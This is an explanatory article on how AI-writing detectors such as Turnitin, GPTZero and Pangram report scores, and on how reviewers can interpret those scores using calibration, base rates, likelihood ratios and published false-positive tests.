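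Yellow and green have a different meaning in GPTZero's browser extension for Google Docs, which can colour every sentence by the detector's confidence that AI wrote it, from green for human through yellow to orange. A reviewer who receives a screenshot with yellow sentences needs to know which GPTZero product it came from.

### Pangram's fractions and SciSpace's probabilities

Pangram reports the fractions of a text that are AI-written, AI-assisted and human, which are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in a sample response in its guide. These fractions are closer to Turnitin's percentage than to GPTZero's. However, Pangram can count a paragraph that a student polished with AI as AI-assisted, whereas Turnitin labels each sentence either AI or human.

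The same sample has the headline "AI Detected" and the short label "Mixed". GPTZero uses "Mixed" for a text that contains both human and AI writing. It would probably classify an essay that a chatbot had polished from start to finish as AI, whereas Pangram could report the same essay as entirely AI-assisted.

Pangram also gives each window of text an AI assistance score from 0 to 1, a label and a level of confidence. In the sample, a window with a score of 0.85 is labeled "AI-Generated" with high confidence, and one with a score of 0.45 is labeled "Moderately AI-Assisted" with medium confidence. The score measures how much AI contributed, much as an EditLens score does, so 0.45 does not mean a 45% chance that AI wrote the window. The level of confidence is separate, so a window could have a moderate score with high confidence or a high score with low confidence.

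SciSpace comes closest to showing the sentence scores. In the sample response in its guide, a sentence about dark matter has a probability of 0.9948, the level "high" and the label "ai". The document has a score of 100, a confidence of 100 and four sentences, all at the high level. The guide doesn't explain how SciSpace calculates the document score, so the score for the sewer essay could be near 30, near 35.5 or something else.

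SciSpace warns that the sentence probability is "not a p-value". A p-value would be the share of human-written sentences that score at least as high as the one in question. If 2% of human-written sentences scored 0.9948 or more, a sentence scoring 0.9948 would have a p-value of 0.02, but the detector's estimated probability that AI wrote it would still be 0.9948. SciSpace also tells developers not to present its results as proof of misconduct and to state the risk of false positives wherever they show a score.

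### Estimating the AI share from word frequencies

Software can also estimate the AI share of a document without first deciding who wrote each sentence. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used such a method on more than two million biomedical papers. The method treats a paper as a mixture of human and AI sentences and looks for the proportion that best explains the paper's words.

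The method starts with two large collections, one of human sentences and one of AI sentences. For each word t, it records the share of human sentences that contain the word, p_t, and the share of AI sentences that do, q_t. It then calculates how likely a sentence x would be if a person had written it:

P(x) = (product of p_t for every word in x) × (product of 1 − p_t for every word not in x)

Q(x) is calculated the same way for an AI-written sentence, using q_t. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 4% of AI ones. The word's presence in a sentence multiplies the ratio Q(x)/P(x) by 4, while its absence multiplies the ratio by 0.96 / 0.99 = 0.97.

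If α is the share of AI sentences in the document, the likelihood of each sentence is a weighted average of the two. The method tries values of α from 0 to 1 and chooses the one that gives the highest total:

total = ln[(1 − α)P(x₁) + αQ(x₁)] + … + ln[(1 − α)P(xₙ) + αQ(xₙ)]

The sewer essay can serve as an example if its scores are converted to likelihoods. If a score of 0.95 means the sentence is 19 times as likely under Q as under P (0.95 / 0.05), and a score of 0.10 means it is nine times as likely under P as under Q, the total is highest at α = 0.299, or about 30%.

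The estimate of 29.9% is lower than the average score of 35.5% because the method takes the rest of the essay into account. Most of the sentences look human, which makes AI authorship less likely for each one. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.89 for the 12 high-scoring sentences and from 0.10 to about 0.045 for the other 28. The revised probabilities average 29.9%.

Forty sentences are too few for a precise answer. Even if every assumption in the example were correct, the 95% margin of error for α would be about 17 percentage points, giving a range from 13% to 47%. Liu and colleagues included only papers with at least 30 sentences in their introduction and discussion, and left out abstracts because they were too short for stable estimates.

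Liu and colleagues cite earlier tests of the method on collections of text with a known AI share, in which the error was below 3.5%. Light AI proofreading raised the estimated share by only about one percentage point, but the estimates were about 50% for text restructured by AI and up to 97% for fully generated text.

For papers accepted in 2021 and 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT's release, the average estimate was about 4% in non-English-speaking countries and 6% in English-speaking ones. By 2024, these averages had risen to about 19% and 17%. Researchers who compare groups of papers can account for the earlier averages, but an estimate of 5% for one student's essay would not be evidence of AI use. The word frequencies also came from biomedical preprints, so anyone applying the method to history essays would need new ones.

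### PaLD: a percentage with a margin of error

*PaLD* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2025) estimates how much of a text AI wrote from a single score for the whole text. An ordinary detector's verdict is a poor guide to that share. Lei and colleagues had an AI model gradually overwrite two human texts while a detector classified each version. The detector still labelled one text as human-written when AI had written up to 75% of it, but labelled the other as AI-written when AI had written only 25%.

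Their method, PaLD, has to learn how the score changes as the AI share increases:

1. Lei and colleagues removed some of the sentences from human texts and had GPT-4o fill the gaps, producing texts with AI shares from about 10% to 90%.
2. A RoBERTa classifier, trained on fully human and fully AI texts, gave each mixed text one score, T.
3. For each AI share, δ, PaLD recorded how often different scores occurred.
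4. When it receives a new text, PaLD calculates how plausible each share is in light of the text's score.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

P(δ | T) ∝ P(T | δ) × P(δ)

P(T | δ) is how often texts with share δ get score T, and P(δ) is how plausible that share is before accounting for the score. PaLD uses the most plausible share given the score as its estimate, and also gives a range that should contain the true share.

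Lei and colleagues tested PaLD on 300 mixed stories and 300 mixed Yelp reviews. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true AI share, in percentage points. PaLD measures the share in characters, not sentences.

| Method | Stories | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| PaLD, from the score of the whole text | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| RoBERTa trained to predict the percentage | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, one sentence at a time | 18.4 | 19.0 |
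| RoBERTa, one sentence at a time | 34.2 | 38.2 |

For the reviews, guessing an AI share of 50% every time would be off by about 21 percentage points on average. Adding up Fast-DetectGPT's sentence labels was barely better, and adding up RoBERTa's was much worse. PaLD was clearly better than guessing 50%, but its ranges were wide. On the stories, they spanned 38.5 points on average and contained the true share 84% of the time.

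PaLD's results varied with the kind of writing. When trained on stories, it had an average error of 15.1 points on scientific abstracts and 22.4 on Wikipedia articles. Lei and colleagues did not test it on student essays.

PaLD is least suitable for deciding whether a text contains any AI writing at all. It estimated that AI had written an average of 13.7% of each entirely human story and 78% of each entirely AI-written one. One likely cause is P(δ), which treats AI shares near 0% and 100% as very unlikely from the start. This assumption suits mixed texts. Treating all shares as equally likely instead raised the average error on mixed stories from 11.6 to 15.5 percentage points.

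A second version of PaLD tries to find which sentences AI wrote. It divides the sentences into two groups in every possible way, joins each group into one text, and chooses the division whose two texts differ most in score. The joined texts are longer than single sentences, so they give the classifier more evidence. This version labeled 83% of story sentences and 80% of review sentences correctly, compared with 65% and 62% for Fast-DetectGPT on single sentences. It labeled every sentence correctly in only about a quarter of the texts.

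Because neither group can be empty, this version always labels at least one sentence as AI, even when a human wrote the whole text. The search also becomes impractical for longer work. The test texts had at most ten sentences, which can be divided in 1,022 ways, while a 40-sentence essay can be divided in about 1.1 trillion. A faster search, which builds the AI group one sentence at a time, labeled 74% of story sentences and 73% of review sentences correctly.

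## Whether a score is the probability that a student used AI

A reviewer who sees "98% AI" on a report may take it to mean a 98% chance that the student used AI. Even if the figure is meant as a probability, it describes the text, not the student. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four claims: that a passage resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that a particular student used AI, and that the student broke a rule. Moving from each claim to the next requires further evidence, and a detector can help with the first two claims at most.

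### Calibration

To test whether a detector is calibrated, so that about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are AI-written, researchers take texts whose authors they know, sort them into ranges by score, and compare the average score in each range with the share of AI texts. The expected calibration error summarizes the gaps:

calibration error = sum over all ranges of (share of texts in the range) × |AI share − average score|

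Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra ran this test in *SnapJudge* (2026) on detectors they had trained on passages from scientific papers. They gave human and AI texts equal weight. The table shows some of the results for their text-based detector.

| Score | AI share, texts like the training data | AI share, texts from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 47.8% | 6.5% |
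| 0.5 to 0.65 | 80.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | 86.1% | 19.6% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 60.3% | 43.0% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Scores near 0 and 1 were reliable on both kinds of text, but scores in between were not. On texts from other sources, a person had written more than half of the passages that scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The calibration error across all the texts from those sources was still only 0.043, because most scored near 0 or 1 and the few in between hardly affected the average. A low calibration error therefore does not mean that a score of 0.85 on a student's essay is reliable.

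Huang and colleagues scored whole passages and tested no coursework, so their percentages do not apply to the sewer essay. But they found middling scores the least reliable, and several sentences in the essay have such scores, including sentence 31 at 0.55.

The same score can also mean very different things in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives false positive rates for several older detectors on a large public test collection. At a threshold of 0.95, Binoculars flagged no human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 1.7% and LLMDet flagged 75.3%. LLMDet's scores cannot have been calibrated for an even mix of human and AI texts. In such a mix, people would have written 43% of the texts scoring above 0.95 even if every AI text scored that high. With calibrated scores, that share would be at most 5%.

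Developers can adjust scores that are too extreme. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) describes a detector that marks passages within scientific papers, and uses a method called temperature scaling. In its simplest form, this divides the classifier's raw output z by a constant T before applying the sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

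Developers choose the T that gives the smallest calibration error on texts with known authors. If T is 2, a raw output of 3.5 is divided by 2, and the score becomes 0.85 instead of 0.97. The ranking of sentences by score stays the same, so the detector gets no better at distinguishing AI-written sentences from human-written ones. A value of T that suits scientific papers may be wrong for history essays.

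Some reviewers may ask a chatbot to rate its confidence that AI wrote an essay, instead of using a detector. *AGENT-X* (2025) tested this with a DeepSeek model and found a calibration error of 0.10, which means the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about ten percentage points on average.

### Turnitin's two sentence error rates

Two error rates with similar names are easy to confuse:

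- false positive rate = human items flagged / all human items
- false discovery rate = human items flagged / all items flagged

Turnitin has published two different measures for sentences and called each a false positive rate. In its 2024 white paper, Turnitin reports that its first detector wrongly flagged 0.42% of the sentences in 719,877 student papers from before 2019. The successor, launched in December 2023, flagged 0.33%. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, puts the rate at around 4% and explains it as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which is a false discovery rate.

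Both figures can be right. Suppose the first detector checks 10,000 sentences, of which AI wrote a tenth:

- It flags 912 of the 1,000 AI sentences, at the recall of 91.22% given in the white paper.
- It flags 38 of the 9,000 human sentences, at the false positive rate of 0.42%.
- People therefore wrote 38 of the 950 highlighted sentences, or 4.0%.

With the same recall and false positive rate, the false discovery rate would be 18% if AI had written 2% of the sentences and 0.5% if it had written half.

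This calculation shows only that the figures are compatible, because they come from different samples. The 0.42% comes from papers with no AI text, and the recall comes from a separate set of 2,970 documents. Turnitin does not describe the sample behind the 4%, but it must have included mixed documents, since 90% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were within three sentences of AI text. Such mistakes cannot occur in a paper from before 2019. A sample in which AI wrote 30% of the sentences and the detector wrongly flagged 1.6% of the rest would also give about 4%.

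A reviewer who mistakes 4% for the false positive rate will expect one or two false highlights in a 40-sentence essay written without AI. At a rate of 0.33%, there would be about one false highlight for every eight such essays.

Turnitin announced in 2023 that its whole-document false positive rate was under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". It explained that it might flag one in every 100 human-written documents. A reader could easily misread the rate as meaning that fewer than 1% of reports above 20% are wrong. The white paper puts the rate at 0.70% for the first detector and 0.51% for the second.

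### How many flagged essays are human-written

To get from a false positive rate to a false discovery rate, a reviewer needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-written essays in the pile before anyone checks it. Bayes' rule combines the base rate b with the recall r and the false positive rate f:

probability that AI wrote a flagged essay = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies the rule to 1,000 essays and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

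| Base rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Human share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 9.8 of 980 | 35% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 52% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When AI essays are rare, a larger share of its flags are false, because there are few AI essays to flag correctly and many honest students whose work can be flagged by mistake. Calibration does not transfer between settings for the same reason. Schnell notes that scores calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not be right for a class where AI essays are much rarer or more common.

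Reviewers seldom know the base rate of AI use, and it varies widely. In Turnitin's early data, just under a tenth of submissions scored 20% or higher, but that figure included assignments that allowed AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's program that bans AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labeled as AI with high confidence. Each applicant wrote five essays, and in the two previous years, applicants with any flagged essays averaged 2.32 flagged essays each. If that average held in 2025, about a quarter of all the essays were flagged. In a supervised handwritten exam, the base rate should be close to zero.

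A university can make a rough estimate from its own reports:

base rate = (share of essays flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the detector in the table flags 5% of essays, the base rate is 0.04 / 0.89, or 4.5%, and students wrote about 19% of the flagged essays themselves. These estimates are sensitive to the false positive rate. If it were 2% rather than 1%, the base rate would be 3.4%, and students would have written 39% of the flagged essays themselves. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this correction, which allows for uncertainty in the error rates and for differences between kinds of web page.

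### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use in the form of odds. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs with AI essays than with human ones. For a flag, it is the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The reviewer multiplies the odds before the check by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a student used AI are 1 to 49 before the check. A flag raises them to 90 to 49, which is a probability of 65%. The remaining 35%, the probability that the student did not use AI, matches the table.

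A likelihood ratio describes the evidence without assuming a base rate, so it is a fairer way to compare scores. Huang and colleagues weighted human and AI texts equally, so their results convert directly to likelihood ratios. On texts from other sources, a score above 0.95 had a ratio of 0.991 / 0.009, or about 110. That would make AI authorship 92% likely at a base rate of 10%, and 69% likely at 2%. A score between 0.8 and 0.95 had a ratio of 0.43 / 0.57, or about 0.75. Scores in this range were slightly more common among human texts than AI texts, so they should have made a reviewer a little less suspicious.

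Ratios for separate pieces of evidence can also be multiplied together. Suppose a flagged essay also cites a book that does not exist, and that this happens ten times as often in AI essays as in human ones. At a base rate of 2%, the odds become 900 to 49, a probability of 95%. The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence occur independently among AI essays and also among human essays. An invented book and a detector's flag might be close to independent, but two highlights from one report are not.

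### GPTZero's stated error rates

GPTZero attaches an error rate to each level of confidence in its result. Its October 2026 guidance defines this as the rate at which GPTZero would identify a document incorrectly:

| Confidence | Stated error rate |
|---|---|
| Highly confident | Less than 2% |
| Moderately confident | Around 10% |
| Uncertain | 14% or higher |

On its page for software developers, GPTZero gives a different figure for high confidence, below 1%. GPTZero also mentions a false positive rate of 1% in its guidance, but on the developer page it claims less than 0.03% for the current version, GPTZero 5.0.

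Neither page describes the mix of human and AI texts behind the error rates for each confidence level, and those rates depend on the mix. Suppose a high-confidence AI result is wrong 2% of the time in a collection that is half human and half AI. Such a result is then 49 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one. At that ratio, about 16% of these results would be wrong in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, and half would be wrong in a class where it wrote 2%.

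Among highly confident results, the error rate could also be higher for "AI" results than it is overall. For example, if 950 of 1,000 such results are "Human" with 5 mistakes and 50 are "AI" with 10 mistakes, the overall error rate is 1.5%, but 20% of the "AI" results are wrong.

The false positive rate also depends on which labels a reviewer treats as a flag. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. It labeled at least one essay as AI with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower levels of confidence, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

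### Why many highlights do not corroborate one another

If a detector's errors were independent, a report with many highlights would be overwhelming evidence. At a false positive rate of 0.33%, the chance that the detector would wrongly flag eight or more sentences in a human essay of 40 is:

(ways to choose 8 sentences from 40) × 0.0033⁸ × 0.9967³² ≈ 77 million × 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 1 in a trillion

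Adding the chances of nine or more barely changes the answer. Eight of 40 is 20%, the point at which Turnitin starts showing a figure. Yet in Turnitin's test on papers from before 2019, the same detector wrongly flagged 0.51%, or about one in 200.

Short papers cannot account for the difference. A 15-sentence paper reaches 20% with only three false highlights. If errors were independent, that would happen in about one in 63,000 such papers. The errors must therefore cluster, so that most honest papers have none and a few have many.

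Turnitin's figures also show how strongly the false highlights cluster. The detector flagged 0.33% of all sentences, and in 0.51% of the papers it flagged at least 20% of the sentences. If all the papers were equally long, the flagged sentences in those papers made up at least 0.10% of all sentences. So at least 31% of the false highlights fell on about one paper in 200.

Overlapping windows are one likely cause, and a student's naturally predictable style is another.

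One highlight from this detector seems to have a likelihood ratio of 0.9506 / 0.0033, or about 288. Multiplying the ratios for eight highlights gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁹, enough to conclude that almost any student used AI. Turnitin's own measurements, however, give a ratio of only 0.9118 / 0.0051, or about 179, for a flagged document. Although the recall figures come from a different sample, no difference between samples could explain a gap that large. A reviewer should therefore count the whole report as one piece of evidence.

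Clustering can also mislead a reviewer who looks at a student's record. Suppose each student submits 40 essays during a degree and the false positive rate is 1% per essay. If errors were independent, about a third of students who never used AI would get at least one false flag. If errors depend on writing style, fewer students would be affected, but those students would be flagged repeatedly. A second flag would look like confirmation of the first, even though the same writing habits caused both.

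### Agreement between detectors

A reviewer who doubts one detector may try another. A second flag is informative if the second detector seldom flags the human-written essays that the first one wrongly flagged.

If 2% of essays are written by AI, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of human essays, a flagged essay has a 65% probability of being written by AI. A flag from a second detector with the same rates raises this to 99.4% if the two detectors' errors are independent. If the second detector instead flags 95% of the AI essays that the first caught and half of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged, its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and raises the probability from 65% to 78%.

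Visokay and colleagues measured such overlap on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when AI text was still rare. They compared Binoculars, which uses word probabilities, with a trained classifier that Pangram released openly. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. This is encouraging for anyone who combines two detectors of different kinds. But the false positives clustered on particular websites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates triggered the classifier. Student essays have no such templates, and a plain, predictable style might well fool both detectors.

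Schnell recounts an earlier experiment that found this kind of overlap. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most. They did so in 18, and those essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Several of the detectors relied on perplexity, directly or indirectly, so they shared a weakness. All seven are now out of date, but the experiment shows that even a unanimous result can be wrong.

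Checking a text with two products from one company can sometimes be useful. Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector. It flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open Pangram classifier had wrongly flagged. The two products overlapped much more in the AI texts they missed. In one test collection, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open classifier had missed, compared with 4% of those it had caught. If neither product flags an essay, the second result therefore adds less evidence that a person wrote it than it seems to.

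Some detectors flag so much human writing that a flag from them is not useful evidence of AI use. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic texts from before ChatGPT and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. A detector at the upper end would flag nearly every essay, whether or not the student used AI. Reviewers can create a similar problem by trying one detector after another until one flags the essay. If five detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, an essay written without AI has a 4.9% chance of being flagged at least once.

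### Methods that limit false positives

Some researchers set the threshold in a way that mathematically limits the false positive rate. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, use conformal prediction, which works with the scores of almost any detector. For a limit of 1%, it could work like this:

1. Collect 999 texts that people are known to have written.
2. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
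3. Use the 990th score as the threshold.
4. Flag a new text only if it scores higher than that.

If the new text is also human-written and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%. This limit holds even if the detector is inaccurate or uncalibrated, though a poor detector will catch few AI texts.

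Zhu and colleagues found that scores rose with the length of the text, so a single threshold missed many short AI texts. They set a separate threshold for each range of lengths instead. Each range needs its own set of human-written texts, with at least 999 texts for a false positive limit of 0.1%.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, report a p-value instead, based on the share of human texts that score higher than the essay. They add the essay to both counts, so if four of 999 human texts score higher, the p-value is 5 / 1,000 = 0.005. They calculate it separately for eight categories, including academic writing, news and legislation, because scores vary considerably between them. If the user does not know the category, the detector reports the largest of the eight p-values. This protects a human writer from being wrongly flagged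 only if the text resembles at least one category, and none of the eight is student essays.

They also tested the detector on an outside collection of 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts. The last column of the table adds the false discovery rate for a base rate of 10%.

| Intended limit | Actual false positive rate | Recall | False discovery rate at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 45.0% | 12% |
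| 5% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 37% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 90.6% | 56% |

At the strictest limit on false positives, the detector stayed within the limit but missed more than half of the AI texts. At the loosest, its false positive rate exceeded the limit, and most of the texts it flagged would be human-written in a population with 10% AI writing. Estimating the probability that a flagged text is AI-written therefore requires a base rate, even when the false positive rate is guaranteed.

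A statistical "guarantee" can also be weaker than it sounds. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) advertised statistical guarantees on the error rates of their detector, AdaDetectGPT, but their 2026 paper states that it does not control false positives. A formula for how error rates behave in theory does not necessarily let a user set a limit on them in advance.

The number of human texts matters as well. The limit in conformal prediction is an average over all the sets of texts that someone might have collected, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) derives a stricter kind of bound, which adds a margin for this risk:

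margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n

Here n is the number of human texts and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a target of 1% and δ of 5%, the bound is 5.4% for 1,000 texts and 1.4% for 100,000. Further terms raise the bound if someone has altered the text being checked.

All these limits depend on the human texts resembling the ones that the detector will later judge. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives on human texts from a standard test collection. But at that threshold, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only and 28.5% of bilingual web pages from before 2022.

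A university could reduce this risk by setting thresholds with its own essays from before ChatGPT, ideally from the same course and of similar length. It would still have to assume that honest students write today as they did then. A threshold that limits the overall false positive rate can also produce a high rate for some students. An overall rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of the students and 5.5% for the rest, who might be writing in a second language. Separate thresholds would fix this only if the university had enough essays from each group and knew each student's group.

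*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) presents a method that directly limits the false discovery rate of detectors that compare a text with a language model's rewrite of it. The method assumes that if AI wrote the original, the original and the rewrite are statistically interchangeable. It starts from the hypothesis that a text is AI-generated and looks for evidence against it, so a "discovery" is a text that it declares human. The guarantee therefore limits the share of AI texts among those the detector clears, not the share of honest students among those it flags.

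## How accurate the scores are on student writing

In recent tests, the leading commercial detectors flag very little human writing, but the share of AI-written texts they catch ranges from a fifth to all. Most of this evidence comes from published writing, because researchers rarely know for certain who wrote a piece of coursework.

Isley and colleagues tested the writing closest to student work. They ran two detectors on admissions essays of 250 to 500 words, written for deadlines in 2020, 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT was released one day before the 2022 deadline, so almost every flag must be a false positive.

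Other researchers used published texts. Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on passages from mathematical papers. Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier Pangram version on abstracts from a multidisciplinary science journal (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organization, used blog posts, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) includes a small check on texts from a public benchmark.

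The table lists these tests from newest to oldest. "Caught" refers to texts that a model wrote in full. Huang and colleagues told their models to match the style of the surrounding paper. The Epoch AI figures leave out a separate set of texts that imitated particular authors.

| Test | Detector | Human texts | What counted as a flag | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
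| Huang and colleagues, October 2026 | Pangram 4 | 3,000 passages | "AI" or "mixed" | 1 | 69% of prose, 32% of proofs |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, October 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 abstracts | Any label except fully human | 1 | 20% to 94%, depending on the model |
| Isley and colleagues, September 2026 | GPTZero 3.9 | Essays by roughly 3,700 applicants | "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | Not measurable |
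| Isley and colleagues, September 2026 | Pangram 3.1 | The same essays | "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | Not measurable |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | Pangram 3.2 | 306 abstracts | Score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 97% |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | GPTZero | The same abstracts | Score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 84% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Pangram 3.3.2 | 495 passages | "AI" | 0 | 100% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | GPTZero | The same passages | "AI" | 0 | 99% |
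| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Originality.ai | The same passages | "AI" | 19 | 99.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources*, May 2026 | Pangram and GPTZero | 200 texts | "AI" | 0 | 100% |

The detector companies did not run these tests, but GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and Pangram gave Huang and colleagues $5,000 in credits.

A detector that makes no errors in a small test may still make some in wider use. One that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of Epoch AI's 495 passages (0.994⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05). In a sample of 200 texts, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% would have about the same chance of flagging none. Nakajima and Mizuno's larger sample is more informative. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts, so its false positive rate on such abstracts is plausibly between 0.0005% and 0.11%.

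When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" results, Pangram's false positive rate rose to 1.4–2.8% of essays, depending on the year. GPTZero's rose to 1.0–1.6% when they counted "mixed" results at any level of confidence. A "mixed" label on an essay of this kind is therefore much weaker evidence than an "AI" label.

The result also depends on which text goes into the detector. Before testing the essays, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks left over from file conversion. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which changed from AI to another label. A student who pastes the assignment question above the answer could conceivably affect the result in the same way.

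### Why recall varies so much

Two of the tests included Pangram 3.3.2, with very different results. Epoch AI had three models write 297 texts from brief requests, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, and Pangram detected all of them. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it missed 6.5% of the abstracts written by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those written by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce a human-written abstract to its key points and then use those points to write a new abstract of no more than 250 words. Epoch AI's passages were about twice as long, and the models that wrote them had to invent the content. Both differences would make Epoch AI's texts easier to detect.

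They can't be the whole explanation, though. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write abstracts from human-written articles, and Pangram 3.2 detected 97% of those abstracts. The choice of model clearly also matters, since Nakajima and Mizuno gave all 23 of their models the same instructions.

A student who gives a chatbot lecture notes and a list of points is following a procedure closer to Nakajima and Mizuno's than to Epoch AI's. Recall on coursework is therefore probably lower than the near-perfect recall in Epoch AI's test.

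Epoch AI also asked the models to imitate particular authors. Pangram missed 10% of these texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the miss rates were 25%, 24% and 29%. Some of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were "mixed" verdicts, and counting those as detections lowers their overall miss rates to 6% and 9%.

Detectors miss some AI text because their thresholds are cautious. Pangram 4 labeled 69% of the AI prose in Huang and colleagues' test as AI or mixed. When they moved its threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 87%. For mathematical proofs, the same change raised the share detected from 32% to 66%.

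### The University of Chicago study and GPTZero's objection

In August 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business published a comparison of GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai. GPTZero did well, but the company behind it objected that the researchers had read the wrong number from the tool's output.

The researchers used *average_generated_prob* as the probability that AI wrote the document. According to GPTZero, this value is the average of the sentence scores, and the document's probabilities are in a separate field, *class_probabilities*. For the sewer essay, the sentence average could be 35.5% while GPTZero was 90% confident that the essay was mixed.

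GPTZero is right about what the number means, but the mistake's effect depends on how the threshold was chosen. In part of the study, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each detector, the one that maximized recall minus the false positive rate. This corrects for scores that run lower or higher than expected, but it doesn't help if the sentence average ranks documents less accurately than the document probability does. The researchers also varied the thresholds, and there a difference in scale could distort comparisons between detectors.

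GPTZero then ran its own test on the study's texts, which were 1,992 human-written reviews, blog posts, news articles and novel excerpts, with four AI versions of each. The AI versions came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all superseded by late 2026.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, December 2025 version | 1 | 52 | 99.3% |
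| Pangram | 1 | 85 | 98.9% |
| Originality.ai | 2 | 1,369 | 81.3% |

The comparison may favor GPTZero, because it compares a December 2025 version of GPTZero with Pangram labels that seem to date from the original study. The figures for Originality.ai are also inconsistent. At 81.3% recall, 1,369 missed AI texts imply a total of about 7,300 AI texts, but GPTZero says that only 6,879 of the 9,960 predictions for Originality.ai succeeded. None of the texts are student essays.

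### The companies' own figures

Pangram states error rates far lower than any independent test could confirm. The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the false positive rate comes from a million English web texts, which would mean about 41 false positives. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% for academic essays.

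An outside researcher would need to test about 75,000 human essays with no false flags to support the false-positive rate Pangram reports. Independent results so far are consistent with that rate, but also with one many times higher. Pangram's reported miss rate is harder to reconcile with outside tests. Pangram 4 missed 31% of the AI prose in Huang and colleagues' test, although Pangram had excluded mathematical prompts from its own test.

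Adam and colleagues, most of whom work at GPTZero, tested five kinds of writing, including essays. For each kind, they used 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. They report that GPTZero flagged fewer than 1% of the human texts and more than 97% of the AI texts in every category. They also found that GPTZero matched or beat Pangram 3.1 in all five categories, but Karr and colleagues found that Pangram 3.2 caught more AI abstracts than GPTZero did.

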